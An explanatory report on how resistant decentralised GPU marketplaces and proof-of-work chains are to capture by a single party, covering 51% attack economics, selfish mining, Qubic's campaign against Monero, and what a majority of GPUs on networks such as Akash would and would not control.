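# How secure decentralised GPU and compute networks are against capture by a single actor

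## Proof-of-work chains, compute marketplaces and what capture means

A decentralised compute network lets strangers rent computers to one another. Someone with a spare GPU (a graphics chip that also does most of the computation in artificial intelligence) offers it at a price, and a customer runs a program on it remotely. The payment usually goes through a blockchain, a public record kept jointly by many computers, which participants can add to but not erase. No single company owns the machines, so the network is governed by rules instead of a company's management. A party that controlled enough of the network could use those rules to its own advantage.

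In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) informally define a system as decentralised if no single entity, or small cluster of entities, can exert meaningful control over it. They add that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. "Control" is hard to define, but it has a fairly precise meaning for Bitcoin and similar chains. This makes them a useful comparison for compute networks, although the two are less alike than their shared vocabulary suggests.

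### How proof of work orders transactions

The owner of a digital coin can sign two payments that both spend it, and everyone then has to agree on which came first. A bank would simply decide. Bitcoin has no bank, and it can't count heads either, because anyone can open a thousand accounts. One party posing as many participants is a Sybil attack, and any open network has to deal with it somehow. Bitcoin's answer is proof of work, which makes computers vote with effort:

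1. Participants called miners gather new transactions into a block. Each block also contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so the blocks form a chain.
2. A miner adds an arbitrary number to its block and runs the whole thing through a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. If the result falls below a target, the miner has won the right to add the block. If not, it tries another number.
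3. The winner sends the block to everyone else and collects new coins and fees. The others check it and start building on top of it.
4. If two versions of the chain exist, participants follow the one with more work behind it.

With a 256-bit hash and a target T, each guess succeeds with probability T/2²⁵⁶, so a miner needs 2²⁵⁶/T guesses on average. Checking the answer takes one hash. A toy target requiring twenty leading zeros in binary would take the miner about a million guesses, but checking would still take only one hash. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, argue that Bitcoin's design depends on this asymmetry. Because checking takes so little computation, every participant can verify the entire history without trusting anyone else.

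A miner's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, and its chance of winning the next block equals its share of the network's total hash rate. Posing as a thousand miners doesn't improve that chance, because the same machines still make the same number of guesses. A miner with more than half of the hash rate can carry out a 51% attack, in which it builds its own version of the transaction history faster than all other miners combined. It can then leave out payments it has already made and block other people's transactions. Moving a coin still requires the signature of the account that holds it, so the attacker can undo its own payments but can't spend other people's coins.

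Many newer chains base voting power on stake instead of electricity use. Stake means tokens that a participant locks up as a deposit, which give voting weight or which the participant can lose for cheating. Validators, the participants who produce blocks on these chains, have influence in proportion to the stake behind them. Most of the chains that record payments for compute networks work this way.

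### One job through a compute marketplace

A compute marketplace is a network in which independent owners, called providers, rent out machines to customers under shared rules. A blockchain, called the settlement chain, records the jobs and payments. Akash, one of the older marketplaces, documents its procedure in enough detail to trace a single job from start to finish.

The customer posts a description of what the job needs (processors, memory, GPUs, a maximum price) to the chain, along with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT, a credit pegged to the dollar. According to Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, this opens an order for roughly five minutes, and bids usually arrive within two. The customer picks one, and the chain records a lease. The customer then sends the detailed instructions directly to the provider, off the chain, and the provider's machine typically starts the program within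 a minute. The chain automatically pays the provider from the deposit with every block, about every six seconds. A bid of 0.01 ACT per block comes to 6 ACT an hour, or 144 a day. When the customer closes the lease, they get back whatever remains of the deposit.

No stage of this procedure tests whether the provider did the work properly, and payment continues for as long as the lease is open. Akash's *How does the Marketplace work?* describes a refundable deposit on every bid and a system for outsiders to vouch for a provider's attributes. These safeguards help a customer choose a provider, but they don't check the output. That is probably fine for hosting a website, since the customer can see whether the site is up. It is much riskier for inference, which means running a trained AI model to get an answer. A provider can run a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and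 the answer may still look plausible.

Lin and Zhang propose a design called the Open Inference Market that adds a check to the sequence. A worker (their word for a provider) quotes a price, and a customer names the model, the deadline and a price cap. Before work begins, a dispatching server called the gateway signs an "envelope" that fixes the exact model, settings and price, so that the gateway can't quietly change the agreement later. The worker returns its output, and worker and gateway both sign a receipt. The receipt must be in a public log before a random number decides whether an auditor will examine the job, typically by running it again. Payments are held for a set period, seven days in their worked example, and a worker caught cheating loses all the payments being held. Whether that is enough to deter cheating depends mostly on how good the auditor is.

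Re-running jobs is a clumsy way to check them, but it is hard to avoid. Checking an inference takes about as much compute as running it, and two providers who run the same job honestly on different hardware can get different answers. Physical facts, such as a GPU's load or location, are also hard to verify. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a study of how to meter GPU capacity, identifies the central difficulty as getting such facts onto a ledger in a form that others can trust. A blockchain can record that a provider reported eight GPUs in Frankfurt, but it cannot confirm that they are there.

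### The networks and their size

Six names come up again and again.

- Akash is a general marketplace for processors and GPUs, where providers bid for customers' jobs.
- Render began as a market for GPU time to draw three-dimensional graphics, and moved to the Solana blockchain before Akash decided to do the same.
- io.net pools GPUs from many owners and rents them out on demand, largely for AI work; it claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026.
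- Golem, one of the oldest projects of this type, lets people rent out the spare capacity of ordinary computers.
- Gensyn is building a network for training machine-learning models on strangers' hardware, with its own methods for verifying the training.
- Bittensor pays participants in its own token for AI work across many specialised sub-networks, or subnets.

In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026), who co-owns a project on Bittensor, counted 128 active subnets on the network in March 2026, each with room for up to 256 participants, and put the market value of its token at $3.4 billion. Bittensor therefore had at most 32,768 places for participants, but the number of people may be much lower because one person can fill many places.

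Akash is much smaller than its prominence suggests. Messari, a crypto research firm, counted an average of 58 active providers and 84 GPUs in use in one quarter of 2026, as TokenPost reported. In May 2026 AMBCrypto gave 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs. Akash lists more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed across the network" among its milestones for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the outside counts unless it is a running total. Customers had spent a total of $5 million on the network by the end of March 2026, according to Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* for Akash. The outside counts of active machines are the better guide for judging capture, but they change quickly. Messari's figure for GPUs in use was down 57% from the previous quarter.

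### What a rented GPU votes on

In Bitcoin, whoever controls most of the computing power can control which transactions enter the ledger. Owning 51% of the GPUs in a compute marketplace usually doesn't give the same control, because the GPUs run customers' jobs while somebody else keeps the ledger. Akash's original design separates the customers, the datacentres that bid for jobs, and the validators elected to run the chain. Someone who bought every GPU on Akash would therefore gain no vote over its ledger, but could censor it by buying enough stake, which doesn't require owning any GPUs.

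Mining is kept separate from useful computing because the results of useful work are usually hard to check. If GPUs earned votes on a chain's history by answering customers' questions, every other participant would have to rerun the models to confirm that the answers were real. Researchers have looked for "proofs of useful work" that would let mining produce something valuable as well, but Lin and Zhang conclude that few useful tasks take a lot of computation to do and very little to check, as hashing does.

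Bittensor falls somewhere between a proof-of-work chain and a compute marketplace. Its "miners" perform a subnet's AI task, such as generating text, rather than mining in Bitcoin's sense. The subnet's validators grade the miners' output rather than produce blocks, and newly created tokens are distributed according to the grades. According to Maymin, 41% of a subnet's new tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. At March 2026 prices, the whole network distributed about $1.2 million a day. Running a GPU on Bittensor earns money but gives no say in the grading, so the validators are a more attractive target for capture than the machines.

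Compute marketplaces also lack the built-in protection that proof of work gives against Sybil attacks. A new identity is just a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate as many as they like. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating sellers in markets where software agents buy services from one another, lists the standard remedies as deposits, proof of work and credentials, all of which also burden honest participants. The same paper cites a cost of $0.0027 for manipulating a median reputation in active marketplaces of that type. These aren't GPU marketplaces, but the figure suggests how little a reputation is worth when nothing expensive backs it.

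### Capture, by what one party controls

Capture means one party gaining lasting control over a network's machines, ledger, payments or rules, or over how work is judged. A party can control one of these without controlling the others, so asking only whether a network is decentralised is too coarse. Lin and Zhang split decentralisation into four powers: owning compute, writing history, judging work and releasing value. They treat the four as independent, so progress in decentralising one doesn't decentralise the others.

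BeeNet, Lin and Zhang's own example, is a live inference network at the first stage of their plan. At this stage, outside owners supply the GPUs and one operator does nearly everything else, including the audits. Such a network could have ten thousand independent GPU owners and still be controlled entirely by one party. It is also hard to confirm from outside that independent owners supply the GPUs. Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 32 requests, and every response carried the same hardware label, so they learned nothing from the labels about independent owners' machines.

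A fifth power is the ability to change the rules, since whoever can replace the software can reassign the other four. Akash provided an example in the autumn of 2026. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, reported that 97.3% of the votes, on a turnout of 69.4%, backed moving Akash's token to Solana. Moving the marketplace itself needs a further vote. If that passes, the power to write the marketplace's history will move from the roughly 100 validators on Akash's present chain to Solana's validators, without anyone having to buy or attack anything. The token holders presumably got what they wanted, but a single holder with enough tokens could use the same procedure.

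| Power | Who holds it on Akash | What one party could do with it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning compute | About 60 providers | Read, spoil or withhold customers' jobs | Whether the machines exist and have separate owners |
| Writing history | About 100 validators, for now | Censor or reorder leases and payments | Who controls the stake behind the validators |
| Judging work | In practice, each customer | Wave through bad work or, where there are formal audits, fail honest work | Who chooses the judges, and how often they err |
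| Releasing value | Escrow code on the chain | Block or redirect payments | Who can alter or pause that code |
| Changing the rules | Token holders, by vote | Reassign any of the other four | How concentrated the votes are, and whether anyone can bypass them |

The last check is there because some networks, including Bittensor, have a root key, which is a key or small set of keys that can change the software or the balances without a vote.

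### Three ways to gain control

The first way to gain control is to buy or rent it. An attacker can rent hash rate on a proof-of-work chain, buy tokens on a proof-of-stake chain, or buy GPUs and list them on a marketplace. Most discussion of 51% attacks is about this route, and its price can be estimated. The price generally rises with the size of the network, and heavy buying tends to push it up further. Rented control lasts only as long as the attacker keeps paying, so a rented majority may be enough for a theft without amounting to capture.

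An attacker can also break into providers' machines without owning any of them. If thousands of providers run the same management software, one flaw in it may open all of their machines. The attacker has to find the flaw or steal a key, which needn't get harder as the network grows. A bigger network may even be a better target, since the same flaw gives access to more machines.

The third way to capture a network is to control it from the start. Founders write the software, often keep a large share of the tokens, and run most of the services in the early days. There can be good reasons for this. Lin and Zhang argue that a useful service first needs someone answerable for delivery, and they would let one operator hold several roles and hand them over in stages. They acknowledge that both the accounts and the audits depend on the operator's honesty until outsiders can check them. Such a founder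 pays nothing for control, so we can't detect this kind of capture by estimating the cost of an attack. We need evidence that the founder has given up the power.

The routes can combine. If a founder keeps a root key for emergencies and an intruder steals it, the intruder gets every power that came with the key, however many independent owners the GPUs have.

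## What it costs to take over a proof-of-work chain

Attackers have carried out 51% attacks on several smaller chains, but never on Bitcoin. The method is the same on every chain, but the cost varies enormously, depending mainly on how much the chain pays its miners and whether their machines have other uses.

### What a majority can and can't do

The classic use of a majority is the double spend, in which an attacker pays for something, receives it, and then erases the payment. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, an economic analysis of blockchain security, describes how it works:

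1. The attacker sends coins to an exchange or a seller, and honest miners add the payment to the chain as usual.
2. The attacker secretly mines a second version of the chain, in which the same coins go to another account of its own.
3. The exchange waits for a few more blocks to follow the payment (on Bitcoin usually six, or about an hour) and then hands over dollars or other coins.
4. The attacker publishes its secret chain once it is longer than the public one. Everyone else's software switches to it, and the original payment disappears.

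A majority miner can also censor payments by refusing to build on any block that contains them. Its own chain eventually overtakes any chain that includes such a block. If it rejects every other miner's blocks, it collects all the new coins and fees.

An actor that takes over a proof-of-work chain can't spend other people's coins or change the rules, for instance to pay itself a bigger reward. Other participants' software checks each block against the rules and rejects any invalid one, however much work went into it.

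### The odds with less than half

Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, calculated the chance that an attacker catches up with the honest miners' chain. Let q be the attacker's share of the hash rate and p the honest miners' share, so that p + q = 1. An attacker who is z blocks behind will eventually draw level with probability (q/p)^z if q is below one half, and with probability 1 if q is one half or more.

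With q = 0.3 and z = 6, the formula gives (0.3/0.7)⁶, or about a 0.6% chance of catching up from six blocks behind. A real attacker is usually closer than that, because it mines in secret while the seller waits and has some blocks of its own by the time the sixth confirmation arrives. Nakamoto's fuller calculation allows for this and gives about a 13% chance of reversing the payment. An attacker that can tolerate failure could try again, and about twenty-two independent attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one success.

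Farokhnia and Goharshady made a similar argument about Bitcoin in 2024. As Dubach summarises their paper in *Bitcoin Security*, an attacker with 30% of the hash rate has a better than 95% chance of reversing six blocks within 34 days. Attacks can therefore succeed with less than 51% of the hash rate, but they are unreliable and failed attempts waste money, whereas an attacker with more than 51% will eventually succeed.

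A double spend can take a long time if the attacker has only a slim majority of the computing power. Budish calculated how long it takes when the attacker spreads its payments over six blocks and then waits for six more. The dollar figures below are based on his results and assume a chain that pays miners $250,000 per block, roughly what Bitcoin has paid in recent years.

| Attacker's share of hash rate | Expected duration on Bitcoin | Cost, in blocks' worth of miner pay | Cost at $250,000 per block |
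|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9.4 hours | 59 | $14.9 million |
| 52% | 5.3 hours | 35 | $8.7 million |
| 55% | 3.3 hours | 24 | $5.9 million |
| 60% | 2.2 hours | 20 | $5.0 million |
| 67% | 2.0 hours | 24 | $6.1 million |
| 83% | 2.0 hours | 60 | $15.0 million |

The cheapest attack uses about 59% of the hash rate. An attacker with barely 51% would pay about three times as much, so the name "51% attack" is slightly misleading.

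### Selfish mining

A miner with less than half of the hash rate can also cheat for a larger share of the rewards through selfish mining, which Eyal and Sirer described in 2014. The miner finds a block, keeps it secret and starts work on the next one, while everyone else keeps working on an out-of-date chain. When the others are about to catch up, the selfish miner publishes its blocks, and theirs drop out of the chain as "orphans". Both sides lose some work, but a big enough selfish miner loses less than its rivals.

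The risky moment comes when the selfish miner is only one block ahead and someone else finds a block. It then has to publish immediately, and two equally long chains compete. Let γ (gamma) be the probability that an honest miner who finds the next block has built on the selfish miner's version. Selfish mining beats honest mining when the miner's share of the hash rate exceeds

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

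If the selfish miner always loses these ties among honest miners (γ = 0), it needs more than a third of the hash rate to gain from the strategy. If half of the honest miners build on its block (γ = 1/2), the threshold falls to a quarter. Under Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula with γ = 0, a selfish miner with 40% of the hash rate gets about 48% of the blocks in the final chain, while one with 25% gets less than 20%.

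A selfish miner who gains a larger share of the blocks doesn't immediately earn more, because orphaned blocks slow the whole chain. The profit comes later, when the software makes mining easier to restore the normal pace. Bitcoin adjusts about every two weeks, so a selfish miner may earn little for a long time first. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, point out that Monero, a privacy-focused coin, adjusts much faster. This makes alternating between selfish and honest mining more tempting on Monero.

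### Why miners' pay limits security

Budish asks what stops someone from simply buying a majority for a few hours. His answer takes three short equations.

Suppose the network has N units of hash rate, each costing c to run for the time it takes to find one block, and each block pays its finder P. Anyone may start mining, so people join while there is a profit to be made and stop when there isn't. Total spending therefore settles at the level of the reward:

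N × c = P.

An attacker who brings A times the honest hash rate (with A above 1) and runs it for t block-times spends A × t × N × c. The chain is safe only if this exceeds V, the amount the attacker stands to gain:

A × t × N × c > V.

Since N × c equals P, the two conditions combine into one:

P > V / (A × t).

In the cheapest attack from the table, A × t is about 20, so each block must pay miners at least 5% of what an attacker could steal. That payment recurs every ten minutes for as long as the chain exists. Protecting against a $1 billion theft would cost $50 million per block, or about $2.6 trillion a year, and protecting against a $40 billion theft would cost the world's entire economic output.

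A bank needs only a few guards because the police and the threat of prison also deter robbers, and one police force can protect thousands of banks. A proof-of-work chain relies only on what it pays miners, so if the amount an attacker could steal grows a thousandfold, that pay must grow a thousandfold too.

By this reckoning, $250,000 per block protects Bitcoin against a theft of only about $5 million. Schwab Asset Management's *Valuing Crypto Through the Lens of a 51% Attack*, published in mid-2026, puts the value that Bitcoin settles each day at $5 billion to $10 billion or more. Double-spending a thousandth of that would cover the attacker's costs. The attack could cost even less, because the attacker, like any other miner, collects the rewards for every block in its replacement chain. Budish shows that these rewards cover the whole cost of the attack if there are no start-up costs, the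 difficulty doesn't change and the coin's price doesn't fall, though he considers those conditions unrealistic.

Bitcoin has survived, so the calculation must be missing something. Most of the missing cost is in the hardware, but part of the explanation is social. Exchanges could freeze an attacker's account, courts could pursue the attacker, and Bitcoin's users could agree to ignore the attacking chain. Budish objects that these responses rely on trusted people, whom Bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary. That seems right as a criticism of the original idea, but it matters less if the question is only whether an attack would be profitable.

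### Single-purpose chips and rentable machines

Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips that compute Bitcoin's hash function and do practically nothing else. They are so much better at it than ordinary processors that, by Budish's estimate, all of Amazon's cloud computers would supply only about 0.05% of Bitcoin's hash rate. An attacker therefore can't get a majority of the hash rate by renting computers from a cloud company, and has to own ASICs or control somebody else's.

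If an attack destroys confidence in Bitcoin, machines that can only mine Bitcoin lose their value. An attacker that owns its machines then loses their full purchase price, on top of a few hours' running costs. For a reward of $250,000 per block, Budish puts the value of the network's mining equipment at about $12.5 billion. An attacker that expected to lose that much would need a prize about 2,500 times as large as if it paid only the $5 million running cost.

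GPUs and ordinary processors give no such protection, because their value hardly depends on whether the attacked coin survives. An attacker can rent them for an afternoon, or use its own machines and then put them back to other work. With this hardware, the $5 million figure is much closer to the true cost of an attack. For a smaller chain, the cost would be lower in proportion to the rewards.

Ethereum Classic, a small chain that split from Ethereum, shows what this can lead to. In 2020 both chains used proof of work, and GPUs that mined one could also mine the other. A great deal of suitable hardware therefore existed outside the smaller chain. Budish lists four attacks on it, three of them within one month:

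| Date | Reported theft | Longest stretch of chain replaced | Equivalent at normal speed | Coin's market value the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 blocks | half an hour | $560 million |
| 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 blocks | 13 hours | $860 million |
| 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 blocks | 15 hours | $840 million |
| 29 August 2020 | unknown | 7,000 blocks | 25 hours | $760 million |

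The last column is evidence against relying on a price crash to deter attackers. Ethereum Classic lost about 12% of its market value between the first August attack and the eve of the third. Other factors presumably affected the price too, but it didn't collapse, so someone holding mining equipment for the coin would have had little to fear from attacking it.

The protection that single-purpose chips provide works best if an attack would ruin the coin, but that also makes the coin a target for sabotage. An attacker could bet on a fall in Bitcoin's price before causing one. According to Budish, open bets on Bitcoin's future price in April 2024 came to about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges, and regulated futures in Chicago added about $9 billion. A single attacker could win only part of those totals.

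In an emergency, users could adopt a new hash function to make the attacker's ASICs worthless. This would also make honest miners' ASICs worthless, so the chain would have to rely on general-purpose hardware until someone designed new chips. The response would work less well against a second attack, because an attacker could rent that hardware.

### Bitcoin's position in 2026

Bitcoin's hash rate averaged more than one zettahash, or 10²¹ guesses, per second in the week to 22 October, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). Most miners join pools, which combine their members' hash rate and share out the rewards to give them a steadier income. A pool's operator normally decides which block its members work on, which concentrates control over the hash rate. On 30 June 2026, four pools directed about 70% of it, according to figures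 that Schwab Asset Management cites.

Those four operators could in principle collude to run a double spend. Schwab Asset Management argues that this doesn't make Bitcoin centralised, because the pools don't own most of the machines and members can leave a pool that misbehaves. This is a good argument against lasting capture, but a weaker one against an attack that ends within a few hours, before most members have checked on their pool. Such an attack would still be hard to hide, because if 70% of the hash rate left the public chain, six confirmations would take more than three hours instead of one, and exchanges would probably notice.

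To gain a majority, an outsider would have to add more hash rate than all the existing miners have combined, because new machines increase the network's total. Schwab Asset Management prices 51% of the existing hash rate at $5.2 billion, for 1.78 million machines, but adding that many would give the attacker only 33.8% of the enlarged network. Getting past half would take about 3.5 million machines, or $10.3 billion at the same price per machine. Manufacturers might make 2.5 million in a good year. Power connections and buildings, scaled up from the firm's figures in the same way, would bring the total to roughly $29 billion. If construction took two years and the honest miners kept expanding, the attacker might still not reach a majority.

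Farokhnia and Goharshady estimated the hardware cost at $6.77 billion, using data from April 2024. Dubach notes that Bitcoin's hash rate has roughly doubled since then, which would raise the figure to between $13 billion and $14 billion if costs rose in proportion. The two hardware estimates are therefore reasonably close, but the analyses differ on whether an attacker could profit. Farokhnia and Goharshady think an attacker could make the money back by betting against Bitcoin, and that 30% of the hash rate, costing about $2.9 billion, would be enough.

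David Rosenthal, a critic whose objections Dubach reports, doubts that anyone could carry out the plan:

- Reaching 30% from outside means adding 43% to the existing hash rate. That would take about two years of spare production from Bitmain, a leading manufacturer, and other miners would notice.
- The machines would need about 9.5 gigawatts of electricity, which isn't sitting unused anywhere.
- The bet itself might fail first. Exchanges close a borrowed position when the price moves too far against it, and in nine months of 2025 a bet against Bitcoin with ten times leverage would have been closed within the month.

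These objections are persuasive for an outsider who has to buy everything, but they apply much less to someone who already controls the machines. Schwab Asset Management estimates that a miner with 60% of the hash rate would spend only about $3.6 million on electricity to rewrite six blocks. The firm concludes that the attack loses money because it would earn $1.5 million in block rewards, but this comparison leaves out the double-spent payments, for which the same analysis elsewhere allows $100 million to $300 million. Most of Bitcoin's defence is the cost of construction, which attackers don't pay if they hijack other people's miners, as happened in November 2026.

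### Whether the move to AI weakens Bitcoin

Some mining companies are converting their sites to AI, which needs the same cheap electricity and often earns more from it. Core Scientific, one of the larger miners, plans to leave Bitcoin mining entirely by 2028, according to Dubach. Schwab Asset Management believes the shift makes Bitcoin more secure over time because a network with more miners and broader participation is harder to take over. It isn't clear why companies leaving would have that effect unless many smaller miners replace them.

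Budish's equations suggest that the running cost of an attack stays about the same in dollars when miners leave. The remaining miners each win more blocks, and total spending on mining still settles at the level of the reward. But the departing companies leave behind used ASICs that are useful only for mining, and a glut of cheap ones would help an attacker. Those companies would also have less to lose if Bitcoin collapsed. However, AI companies are now competing for the large power connections that an attacker would need.

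The net effect is probably a small loss of security, and it hasn't shown up as a lasting fall in the hash rate. A bigger concern is that miners' reward per block will halve in April 2028, from 3.125 to 1.5625 bitcoins. Unless the price or fees rise to make up for it, the largest theft that Bitcoin can deter will halve too. Dubach adds that miners with worn-out equipment may then have little to lose from one last attack.

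### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Qubic is a blockchain network that redirects its miners' machines to outside computing tasks. In August 2025 it used them to mine Monero. Monero's hash function is designed for ordinary processors, so Qubic's miners didn't need special equipment. Qubic said it sold the Monero coins they earned, used the money to buy back and destroy its own tokens, and paid the miners a bonus. It described the result as a "51% takeover".

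This was difficult to check because Monero hides who receives each payment, including block rewards. Lee and Kim ran their own Monero node, queried other public nodes, and recorded the jobs that Qubic's pool handed out. They also found that Qubic's blocks had a recognisable pattern in a field that miners can fill as they like, and used it to identify 13,000 blocks.

Members of the Monero community had separately compiled a list by monitoring Qubic's network, and their list included 12,989 of the 13,000 blocks. Qubic also published its "view keys" after each week ended, which let anyone confirm which rewards it had received. In the end, Lee and Kim attributed 13,782 of 58,944 observed blocks to Qubic.

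That is an average share of 23.38% over about eleven weeks. Qubic's share approached or briefly passed 50% in some hours, but it didn't reach 51% over any full day or week. The hourly peaks are weak evidence of a majority because Monero produces only about thirty blocks an hour, so luck strongly affects the hourly share. A miner with a steady 35% of the hash rate would find half or more of the blocks in roughly one hour out of fifteen.

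The campaign did disrupt Monero. Lee and Kim identified ten periods with sustained bursts of orphaned blocks, during which Qubic's share averaged 28.33%. Monero's orphans normally came almost always one at a time, but in these periods whole runs of blocks dropped out of the chain. Payments accepted after only one or two confirmations were therefore riskier than usual.

Qubic earned no extra mining income from the campaign. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to zero and selfish mining was profitable only with more than a third of the hash rate. Qubic usually had less than that. It earned 11,045 blocks over the ten periods and the gaps after them, when mining was easier. Honest mining would have earned it about 11,505, so the campaign reduced its rewards by 4.0%.

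Poor execution made Qubic's results worse. In the period when its share was highest, at 38%, it won none of the fourteen observed races between equally long chains. At times its machines competed with each other by mining two different blocks on top of the same parent.

Monero's supporters responded by connecting to Qubic's internal network, reconstructing blocks it was keeping secret, and trying to publish them early. Qubic encrypted its messages, at first so weakly that the observers recovered the key. It then changed its encryption several times, and finally left some transactions out of the jobs it sent to miners so that outsiders couldn't rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim couldn't establish whether the early publishing reduced Qubic's earnings. Developers also discussed changing Monero's rules to penalise blocks that arrive suspiciously late, but such rules depend on assumptions about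 how fast honest miners' blocks travel.

Qubic never held a lasting majority, so its takeover claim was false in the sense that matters for capture. Lee and Kim suggest that the publicity could still have been worth more to Qubic than the rewards it lost, although there was little sign of this in market prices. Monero's price ended the period 1% lower, while Qubic's own token fell by 43%.

The way Qubic assembled its hash rate is more worrying for compute networks. It already had a network of independently owned computers and a way to pay their owners, and it could aim those computers at a smaller chain by changing the jobs it sent out. It didn't have to buy machines or break into anyone's. Qubic also appeared to tighten its control over the jobs and rely on fewer dispatching points as Monero's supporters got better at watching it. A handful of dispatchers decided what many people's machines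 attacked.

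## What a majority of the GPUs gives in a compute marketplace

A company that owned 51% of the GPUs on Akash would have a lot of influence over Akash's customers but none over its ledger. In contrast, a miner with most of Bitcoin's computing power can rewrite recent payments, but it learns no secrets because the transactions are already public.

### Why the ledger stays out of reach

A provider on Akash can't replace the chain with a longer one, as a majority miner can, because its GPUs play no part in choosing blocks. If the provider published its own version of the history, other participants' software would reject it because it lacked the validators' signatures, which the provider couldn't produce by adding GPUs.

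A provider with most of the GPUs can't reverse a payment, take the deposit for a job it didn't win, or keep a rival's bids off the chain. The vote to move Akash's token to Solana was weighted by stake, so owning GPUs gave a provider no votes.

### What the machines do give

A provider's direct power comes from the jobs on its own machines, and the most serious part of that power is probably the ability to read them. Lin and Zhang accept that the owner of an ordinary machine can read every prompt sent to it. Their design sends a job to outside machines only if the customer has agreed to this, and keeps sensitive work on hardware that the customer or the operator trusts. They also note that a provider might earn more by reselling prompts than by skimping on computation. Their penalties for cheating are based on the assumption that saved computation is the only gain, so the penalties may be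 too small to deter a provider that has a buyer for the data.

A provider can also alter results, for instance by running a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or switch off its machines. The damage from either grows with the number of jobs the provider handles.

Rewards also grow with a provider's share. If a network shares out new tokens according to capacity, a provider with 51% of the capacity gets 51% of the tokens. A majority miner on Bitcoin can collect all of the rewards by rejecting everyone else's blocks, but a GPU provider gains no comparable advantage when its share passes one half.

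### A job spread over eight machines

Suppose a customer spreads a job over eight randomly chosen machines, and one provider owns a share s of all the machines on the network. Each choice misses that provider with probability 1 − s, so all eight miss it with probability (1 − s)⁸. The provider therefore holds at least one of the eight with probability

1 − (1 − s)⁸.

With 30% of the machines, this comes to 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

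| Provider's share of machines | Machines it holds, on average | Chance of holding at least one | Chance of holding all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 34% | 1 in 26 billion |
| 10% | 0.8 | 57% | 1 in 100 million |
| 30% | 2.4 | 94% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 49% | 3.9 | 99.5% | 1 in 300 |
| 51% | 4.1 | 99.7% | 1 in 220 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 99.99% | 1 in 17 |

Going from 49% to 51% of the GPUs makes hardly any difference in a compute marketplace, whereas the same increase in hash rate makes an enormous difference on a proof-of-work chain. By Nakamoto's formula, a miner with 49% of the hash rate who is a hundred blocks behind has about a 2% chance of ever catching up, while one with 51% is certain to.

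The relevant column depends on the job. If every machine needs the whole of a confidential document, a provider that holds just one of them can read it. If each machine gets a different eighth of the document, a provider with 30% of the machines will on average see 30% of the text. A calculation that needs all eight parts will stall if one machine withholds its part. But if the eight machines run identical copies of a website, the provider has to hold all eight to take it down.

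Spreading a job across more machines therefore makes it harder to shut down but easier to spy on. With twenty machines instead of eight, the provider with 30% of the GPUs has a 99.9% chance of holding at least one, while its chance of holding all of them falls to about one in 29 billion.

These figures hold only if the choice is random and the customer knows how many machines belong to the same owner. Lin and Zhang calculate that if three copies of a service ran on separate home computers, each available 90% of the time, at least one copy would be available 99.9% of the time if their failures were independent. They warn that real failures are correlated and recommend spreading copies over separate power supplies and networks. Common ownership is an extreme case of this correlation, because someone who owns all three computers under different names can switch off every copy at once.

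The choice may not be random either. On Akash the customer picks the provider. On io.net a central, closed-source platform decides which machine runs what, according to Own Your Mind's *Distributed hardware, centralised control* (2026), a newsletter issue that rates compute networks. Whoever controls such a platform could send all eight parts of a job to one provider, even if that provider had few machines.

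### What keeps a large provider in check

A provider that overcharges or does bad work can lose its customers. In Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*, Akash co-founder Greg Osuri describes Akash's pricing as a reverse auction, in which customers state what they need and what they will pay, and providers bid for the work. A large provider that bids too high will lose the job to any rival with a suitable machine free.

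That last condition matters more than whether the large provider has over half of the machines. Suppose a network has K interchangeable GPUs and customers want D of them. A provider with share s leaves (1 − s)K GPUs in other hands, so customers can manage without it as long as

s ≤ 1 − D/K.

Akash Network found 645 GPUs in one count, of which customers were using 427. The other 218 were idle, so a provider with up to 34% of the GPUs could have left without causing a shortage, once its customers had moved. If a provider with 51% had left, the remaining 316 GPUs would have fallen short of demand by about a quarter. On a busier network, the loss of a much smaller provider could cause a shortage. With 95% of the GPUs in use, losing a provider with 6% of them would leave some customers without a machine.

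When the other providers are full, a provider with most of the GPUs can raise its bids towards the highest price that customers will accept. Ordinary cloud companies limit that price, because customers can switch to them. The limit is weaker when GPUs are scarce everywhere and cloud prices are also high. It may also do little for customers who came to the marketplace because a cloud company had turned them away.

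GPUs also aren't fully interchangeable. A large AI model may need more memory than a gaming card has, so only providers with high-end cards bid to run it. A provider with a tenth of a network's GPUs could therefore own all the ones suitable for that model.

New providers should eventually bring prices down. On most marketplaces anyone with a spare GPU can join, and the hardware is already paid for, so the main extra cost is electricity. But Lin and Zhang's figures suggest that it is harder to compete than to join. At the prices their example network, BeeNet, publishes, an owner earns $0.056 per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Their estimate of the owner's electricity cost depends heavily on how busy the card is:

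| Speed of the card | Electricity per million tokens | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second, one request at a time | $0.078 | a loss of $0.022 |
| 400 tokens per second, in batches | $0.019 | $0.037 |
| 1,600 tokens per second, in batches | $0.005 | $0.051 |

A provider with most of the customers can fill its batches, so it can make a profit at prices where a newcomer with only occasional requests would lose money. It could keep competitors out this way without doing anything improper. A fair dispatcher could help by giving newcomers enough work to fill their batches. The barrier on Render is more direct. Own Your Mind reports that the network decides who may join.

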